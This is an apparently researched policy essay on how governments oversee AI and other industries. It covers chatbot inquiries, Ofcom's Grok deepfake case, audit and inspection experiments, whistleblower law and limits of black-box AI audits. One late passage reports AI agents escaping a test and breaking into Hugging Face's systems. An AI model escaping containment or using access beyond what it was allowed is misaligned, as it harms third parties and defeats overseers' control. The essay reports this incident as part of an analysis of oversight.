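Texas's attorney general was the first state official to act, opening an investigation of Character Technologies and other companies in December 2024. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies, in a joint letter with no legal force, that they would answer for knowingly harming children. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Its claims, like those in the families' complaints, are allegations.

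### What the federal agencies did

On 11 September 2025 the FTC announced orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test chatbots for harm to children before and after release, how they approve characters, and how they make money from users' engagement. These are the right questions because parents cannot see the company files that contain the answers.

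But the FTC used its 6(b) power, which is for studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. The companies had 45 days to reply, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the agency often takes years to review such answers and publish a report. Lennett noted in *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* that the FTC had set no date for finishing. The agency does not appear to have published anything in the 15 months since.

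The FTC has also started an investigation, separate from the companion study, that could lead to enforcement. It began in the summer, and in October 2026 the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The investigation shows that general consumer law gives the FTC some authority over chatbot makers, whatever their users do with the product.

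The FDA can regulate software as a medical device only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating depression. On 6 November 2025 its digital health advisers met to discuss mental health devices built on generative AI. The FDA had not yet authorised any such device, so the advisers were considering products that companies might submit later. They had no power to bring ChatGPT or Character.AI under the device rules, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision-support software did not settle whether those rules cover such chatbots.

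This boundary gives companies a perverse incentive to avoid testing their chatbots as treatments. A company that tests its chatbot as a treatment for depression and advertises the results has to satisfy the FDA, while one that calls its product a companion can avoid this, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. Woebot closed its therapy chatbot, which gave largely scripted answers, in June 2025, while much less predictable general chatbots stayed on the market. Woebot's founder blamed the closure mainly on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

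### What the states added

Since August 2025, Illinois has banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The state's professional licensing department can fine violators, which gives one agency clear authority over anyone who offers AI therapy. However, the ban may not cover a companion app that never claims to offer therapy.

New York and California instead wrote rules specifically for companion chatbots. Both states require companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The attorney general enforces New York's law, while California's SB 243 also lets people who have been harmed sue, so, as Mills pointed out, they don't have to wait for a regulator.

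From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be one of the few ways any public agency routinely gets information about companion chatbots. The count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a chatbot attracts many distressed users or that its software is good at recognising them.

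Companies also changed their products before any agency had ruled against them. In October 2025 Character Technologies announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. The announcement came a year after Garcia sued and seven weeks after the FTC's orders. The company was also facing bad publicity, so it is impossible to say how much each kind of pressure contributed.

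### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social network, X, and as a separate service. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, users in late 2025 were using it to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed. Many of the pictures then spread on X.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 16 January X had said that Grok would stop producing sexualised images of real people where they are illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation, according to *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, by the law firm CMS.

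Ofcom was using the Online Safety Act, which Parliament designed mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained how the Act applies to chatbots.

| What happens | Whether the Act applies |
|---|---|
| Grok makes an illegal image and a user posts it on X | Yes, X has duties to limit its spread |
| A chatbot searches several websites to answer a question | Yes, it counts as a search service |
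| A standalone chatbot makes a pornographic image | Partly, the provider must check users' ages |
| A chatbot talks privately to one user, with no searching, sharing or pornography | No |

Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. It could only consider whether xAI was keeping children away from pornography. Age checks may prevent children from seeing such images, but they do not protect the people whose photographs are altered.

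Other laws covered part of this gap. Sharing an intimate image without consent, whether real or artificial, was already a crime, and creating or requesting one became a crime on 6 February. These offences applied to users, while data protection law applied to the companies. On 3 February the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened its own investigation of both X and xAI, planning to examine whether they had processed personal data lawfully and had built in safeguards against harmful images.

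Parliament added further rules in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, the act requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours and creates offences aimed at the software that generates them. It also lets ministers bring more chatbots under the Online Safety Act. In September Ofcom warned platforms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

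The investigation of X has moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still had no provisional decision at its latest update on 14 October, 275 days after it opened. Ofcom must send X its provisional findings and consider the reply before it can impose a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Part of the harm may have stopped within days, but nobody has yet established whether X broke the law.

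Ofcom did find a fault that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It learned from X's records, which it could demand because the Act covers X, that accounts without a completed age check could still see restricted pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without ruling on it.

### What three regulators told Parliament

The day after Ofcom explained the limits of its authority, it appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights with the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). According to the transcript, *Uncorrected oral evidence* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the shortage of money that Computer Weekly blamed for reactive enforcement was mainly the EHRC's problem. Tom Gordon, an MP, introduced the word "reactive" and connected it with the speed of change.

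Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said its budget had been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal duties. She put the cut at 35 per cent in real terms. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before its spending review, but had not done so with the EHRC. The commission can demand the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, but it can't afford to do this often.

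Andrew Breeze of Ofcom also named the pace of change as the biggest difficulty, but called it "a challenge that we are resourced to meet". Ofcom had about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning and an estimated 150,000 online services to regulate, or about 2,500 for each specialist. William Malcolm said the ICO had sufficient powers over personal data and was about to get more, including the power to compel witnesses. He stressed its proactive work with developers before they release products. Companies must also consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of data.

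The committee's chair asked whether anything fell outside all three remits. Breeze said that nothing immediately came to mind, then mentioned chatbots and image generators as "edge cases". He later identified a gap in that Parliament had deliberately given Ofcom no power over legal misinformation, except where it harms children, and he knew of no other British body with that power.

Regulators with overlapping remits talk to each other. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and coordinated their Grok investigations. They also belong to a forum with the competition and financial regulators. The EHRC is not a member. Breeze thought four members was about right because a larger group would be harder to coordinate.

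Birtwistle was more pessimistic, telling the committee that Britain has no regulator for AI in recruitment and employment, or in large parts of government such as benefits and tax, and that education regulators have no explicit remit over technology in schools. Stephenson gave an example of what can happen in such areas. The tax authority had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country, but 63 per cent of those it identified had not left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland, so their return did not appear in the travel data.

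### Whether general law is enough

Birtwistle's list covers areas with no *sector* regulator. The usual reply is that general law still applies there. Whatever technology they use, employers may not discriminate, companies may not deceive customers or sell them defective products, and anyone who handles personal data must do so fairly. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that regulators moved quickly against Grok because the harm was already illegal and nobody needed persuading that it was serious. On this view, much effective AI regulation will come from applying existing prohibitions to AI.

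Cases involving companion chatbots partly support this argument. Product liability law gave Garcia a claim when no agency had made any inquiries. Italy's data protection authority acted even earlier, ordering Replika in February 2023 to stop using Italians' data, and later fined its maker €5 million, partly over inadequate age checks. Neither Garcia's claim nor the Italian action required a law about AI. But the Italian fine took more than two years, and the American settlements leave other companies without a ruling on what a safe design would be. Equality law also offers little help to a teenager harmed by a chatbot that treats all its users equally badly.

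General law also depends on people being able to enforce it. Birtwistle cited a legal analysis commissioned by his institute, which found that people would usually fail to enforce their data rights and human rights in practice. Stephenson described a black delivery driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. He could afford to go to court only because the EHRC supported him, and its budget limits how many such cases it can take.

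The argument is stronger for Grok, at least for images on X. X changed the software within two weeks of Ofcom's first contact, but only in places where the images are illegal. Just Security points out that someone abroad can still make such an image of a person in Britain and send it there within minutes. Grok's standalone service also remained outside Ofcom's main powers, so ministers needed new legislation to cover it.

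They have only begun to use it. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on creating a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. Reuters's *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the government had already decided to close the gap and was consulting on how to do it. Regulations should follow in 2027, at least a year after the images appeared.

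The new rules would cover standalone Grok. They would also cover a companion chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide, because such encouragement is illegal content. They would do much less about a chatbot that gradually makes a teenager dependent on it, because each message may be lawful. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) also acknowledges that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for regulators to find. Journalists and victims could see the Grok pictures because they were on a public network, but Ofcom will have no such help with private conversations unless companies have to report the harm that occurs in them.

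## What experiments and comparisons show about inspections, audits and reporting

The agencies in these cases differ in powers, budgets and industries, so their records alone can't show which difference matters. Economists have come closer to an answer by changing one part of an oversight system, or by studying a change that happened for unrelated reasons, such as the office move that left hundreds of American thrifts almost unsupervised. Very few of these studies concern AI, and most are about polluting factories, dangerous workplaces and false accounts.

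### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit an outside audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Auditors who cheat can lose their certification, and a plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as employers do under New York City's hiring law.

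Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The economists ran an experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

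1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

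Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system. The clearest evidence of false reporting is for particles in smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit for 73 per cent of plants, and readings above the limit for only 7 per cent.

The engineers' readings strengthen the suspicion that auditors invented numbers. The engineers found only 19 per cent of plants in the narrow band just under the limit and 59 per cent above the limit. Their readings would have bunched under the limit too if plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, which they might do because cleaning costs money. The same would be true if the industry had persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants could just meet, which would be a form of capture. The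 engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. This fits with invented readings, because an auditor has no reason to make up an especially low number when one just under the limit attracts little attention.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new terms applied, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far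 above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each change contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the readings, and checks are weaker if the auditor still needs the plant's business next year. The reform also did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether. In a typical year, about 30 per cent of plants submitted no report under either system, usually claiming that the rule did not apply to them. New York's employers can make a similar claim about their hiring tools.

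The city could look for the same pattern in its published audits. A cluster of impact ratios just above 0.80 would be a reason to check those audits, but checking would mean repeating them with the same applicants' data, which employers and vendors hold. Auditors of hiring tools also have more discretion than someone measuring smoke. They may decide which employers' data to pool and how to treat applicants who did not state their sex, so they can produce a flattering ratio without inventing data. Assigning auditors at random would remove their reason to please the employer, but the city would probably also have to prescribe the audit method.

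### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

Inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections look harmful, as a similar comparison would for bank supervision. California's safety agency, however, randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 per cent and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or closed more often.

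The Department of Labor's review rated the study's evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which workplaces were in the draw but not picked, so they had to find comparable ones themselves.

The same team later studied a federal programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose by lottery among workplaces with high injury rates, so the researchers could follow both those selected and those not. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) reported in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. But their pre-specified analysis of 13,251 workplaces showed a fall of only 3 per cent over about four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. If inspections had no effect, a difference that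 large would still occur about 7 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap arises because OSHA inspected only four-fifths of the workplaces it drew in the lottery, and within three years it also inspected 24 per cent of those it did not draw. The difference in inspections between the two groups was therefore smaller than the lottery suggests. Allowing for the missed inspections raises the estimate to 4 per cent, or 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection. Allowing for the extra inspections would raise it further, but that is harder to do well. The figure from the advance plan deserves more weight than usual, because researchers who can choose their method afterwards may settle on a favourable one. Inspections still look cheap on that figure, since at about $3,400 each they cost OSHA some $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

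In a second experiment in Gujarat, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of inspection at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen. Officials had been inspecting half the plants less than once a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might receive ten visits. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the officials' choices cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

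These results are compatible. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee each year, so a random visit in a dangerous industry could easily find a hazard that nobody had dealt with. In Gujarat, officials already knew many of the worst plants, and an extra random visit usually went to a plant with less to fix. How much more inspections help therefore depends on how well officials already choose where to inspect.

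Regulators probably choose which AI users to inspect less well than Gujarat's pollution officials choose factories. An inspector can often see or smell that a factory is dirty, but can't tell from visiting a lender's office that its model penalises graduates of certain colleges. Even in Gujarat, the officials had poor information about pollution, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An agency that relies on complaints will investigate the harms people complain about, as happened with the Apple Card.

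Random inspections could help an agency estimate how common violations are, even if they find fewer per visit. Suppose an agency examines 100 lenders a year, 80 on suspicion and 20 at random, and finds serious bias at 3 of the 20. It can then estimate that about 15 per cent of all lenders have the problem, though with so few inspections the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. The 80 inspections made on suspicion can't provide such an estimate.

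### Regulators that use AI to choose targets

Agencies can also use machine learning to decide which firms to inspect. OSHA has tended to pick workplaces with bad injury records. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries, with no more inspections, by inspecting the workplaces where a model predicted that a visit would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), they estimate the possible gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, worth almost $1 billion.

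This was a calculation from past records, and OSHA has not tested it in a trial. Inspectors might ignore the model's recommendations, and employers who learned which records it used might change how they keep them.

The calculation was possible because of the lottery. Ordinary inspection files record violations only at places inspectors visited. If inspectors have rarely visited small warehouses, a model trained on those files may rate small warehouses as safe and keep sending inspectors elsewhere. Random inspections provide data without this bias, so an agency that let a model choose every inspection would gradually lose the data it needs to check the model.

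OSHA also had years of injury records to learn from. Few agencies have anything similar for harm done by AI, and most financial authorities do not collect data on which firms use it. Mistakes are also inevitable, as the British tax authority's search for child benefit claimants abroad showed. Wrongly stopping someone's benefits does much more damage than an unnecessary inspection, which takes up an employer's afternoon, so a fairly inaccurate model may be good enough to choose inspections but not to decide cases.

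### Who reveals corporate fraud

Harm also comes to light in ways other than inspections and audits. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who had started the disclosure. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee known as its whistleblower.

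| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators of the company's industry and other non-financial regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The SEC polices company accounts, but regulators with other responsibilities revealed nearly twice as many of these frauds. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to how easily each group can get information. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, while an SEC official has to search thousands of companies for it. People with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to detect a fraud than people relying on public information. This advantage disappeared in the biggest cases, presumably because outsiders thought those cases worth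 investigating.

This is fairly good news for governments that leave AI to sector regulators. A bank examiner reading files for another reason may notice that a model behaves oddly, a chance that an official at a central AI agency would not have. The finding is less encouraging for agencies such as New York City's consumer department, which seldom see inside the firms they oversee. Fraud also differs from most of the harms in these cases because someone at the company usually knows about it, whereas hospital staff may not know how many cases their sepsis model misses until someone measures it.

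### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck and colleagues' percentages cover only frauds that somebody revealed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many were never revealed. It uses the collapse, after the Enron scandal, of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited Enron and about a fifth of all large listed American companies. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and investors were also suspicious of these companies.

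If fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former clients, then

chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies with a revealed fraud / share of former Andersen clients with a revealed fraud

Suppose that frauds come to light at 20 of every 1,000 ordinary companies and at 60 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients. The ordinary companies presumably had 60 frauds too, so normal scrutiny finds a third of them. If the extra scrutiny missed another 20, there were 80 frauds in all, and normal scrutiny finds only a quarter. The formula thus gives an upper limit on the share of frauds that normal scrutiny detects. The economists counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, to rule out the possibility that companies behaved better because they knew they were being watched.

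Their estimates range from 29 to 52 per cent, depending on the measure of misconduct. They consider 33 per cent the best estimate, with a 95 per cent interval from 24 to 45. On that basis, about one large listed company in ten was committing securities fraud in an average year.

The estimate could be wrong if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than most companies. Earlier studies found that they did not have to correct their accounts more often than similar companies, which is reassuring but not conclusive. Nearly all these cases also ended in settlements, so some of the accusations prompted by suspicion may have been against honest companies. If 15 of the 60 frauds in the example were false alarms, the normal detection rate would be 44 per cent instead of 33.

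Auditors, analysts, journalists and lawyers all look for fraud at large listed companies, yet they still seem to miss about two-thirds of it. Detection is probably worse for a landlord's or employer's software that nobody outside has examined, but the fraud figure can't be applied directly to such software. Researchers also couldn't easily use the same method to estimate how many faults go undetected after a scandal over one AI vendor, because the vendor's customers all use the same product and so would be more likely than other companies to have the fault. Random inspections would give a more reliable estimate.

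### Rewards and protection for insiders

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such rewards are most often available in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the health care frauds in Dyck and colleagues' earlier study, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between industries. The rewards were not assigned at random, so something else about health care could explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that the rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees who won these rewards collected $46.7 million on average.

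Legal protection seems to have achieved less. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, forced out or given lesser duties. The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 45 per cent of the employee cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was supposed to protect employees from such reprisals, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it affected who revealed fraud. After the act, the share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent, which they link to a new standard that made auditors more responsible for finding fraud. Arthur Andersen's collapse must also have frightened other accounting firms, and there were few cases after the reforms, so neither result is firm.

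Rewards tied to government losses do little to help most people harmed by AI. An employee who knows that a hiring model rejects older applicants can rarely use the False Claims Act, because the government has usually lost no money. An agency could instead pay whistleblowers a share of the fines it collects. New York City's daily fines might then give an insider a reason to report, and the insider would also know how much weight the employer gives the tool's score.

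### What AI workers can report

Recent laws for AI workers mostly protect whistleblowers rather than reward them, and concern the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

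"Illusion" may be too strong a word, because SB 53 also requires developers to publish certain safety information and forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that breaking these rules violates California law, so the state's whistleblower protections cover any employee who reports it. The protection is weaker for an employee who reports a danger that no rule yet forbids. SB 53 also does little for an engineer at an insurer who thinks its software wrongly ends nursing care, because the law is aimed at developers and the harm to each patient is far below its threshold for catastrophic risk.

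The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025 and sent to committee, would go further. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. In June 2026, senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, including for contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, note that this standard has applied to federal employees for decades without courts requiring proof of a catastrophe.

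New York has tried to get information with the powers it already has. In September 2026, its attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous portal (FingerLakes1.com, *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). From January 2027, the state's RAISE Act will also require large developers to report safety incidents quickly. Anonymity fits the fraud evidence, since so many employees in those cases hid their names. However, an anonymous tip is harder to follow up, and in a small team the employer may guess who sent it.

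A dispute at OpenAI shows how much outside evaluators may depend on a company's employees. In late September 2026, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a contact for evaluators investigating a serious incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. They dispute this and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as proof that voluntary oversight fails. The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI or the researchers are right, but employees elsewhere now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

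In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Turner and colleagues write that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that outside investigators found at least one other incident that OpenAI had not disclosed for weeks. A hacked company can often detect the breach itself, but a rejected job applicant cannot tell whether the rejection was unfair.

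Workers may also stay silent because they expect nothing to come of a report. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reported on an AI Whistleblower Initiative survey of staff at leading AI developers, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Dissatisfied employees are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the unanimous result may not be typical of the industry. The respondents' doubt is still reasonable, because an agency can't act on a tip if nobody there is able to assess it.

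### Expertise and access

The evidence on regulators' expertise is much weaker than the evidence on auditors' pay. In *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), Aitken and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied British regulators' readiness for AI. They reported gaps in skills and coordination, and proposed a shared hub where agencies could pool knowledge. They relied largely on regulators' own accounts, which show what officials feel they lack but not how many more harms they would detect if they had it.

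State auditors found far more potential problems than New York City officials had in the same published bias audits. The comparison is rough because the auditors may have been more thorough as well as more expert.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, they can only give the system inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine its internal calculations and retrain it to see what it is capable of. Outside-the-box access gives them records such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. The paper argues for white-box and outside-the-box access on technical grounds. Unlike the Gujarat study, it does not base its case on an experiment, which here would mean assigning real audits to different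 levels of access.

The weakness of black-box testing is plainest with rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. An auditor who tries 10,000 typical conversations has a chance of only

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

of seeing it even once, while a service with a million conversations a day produces about ten cases daily. An auditor with white-box access can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail. One with access to the company's records could look for cases that have already happened, although somebody would have to read or filter a very large number of private conversations.

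For lending and hiring, records of decisions are probably more useful to an auditor than the model's internals. An auditor can send a lender pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's race or name. In the earlier example of a college's default rate, both applications in each pair would get the same result, so the auditor would miss the gap in approval rates between racial groups. A list of real applicants, with their estimated race and the lender's decisions, would reveal the gap even if the auditor never saw how the model worked.
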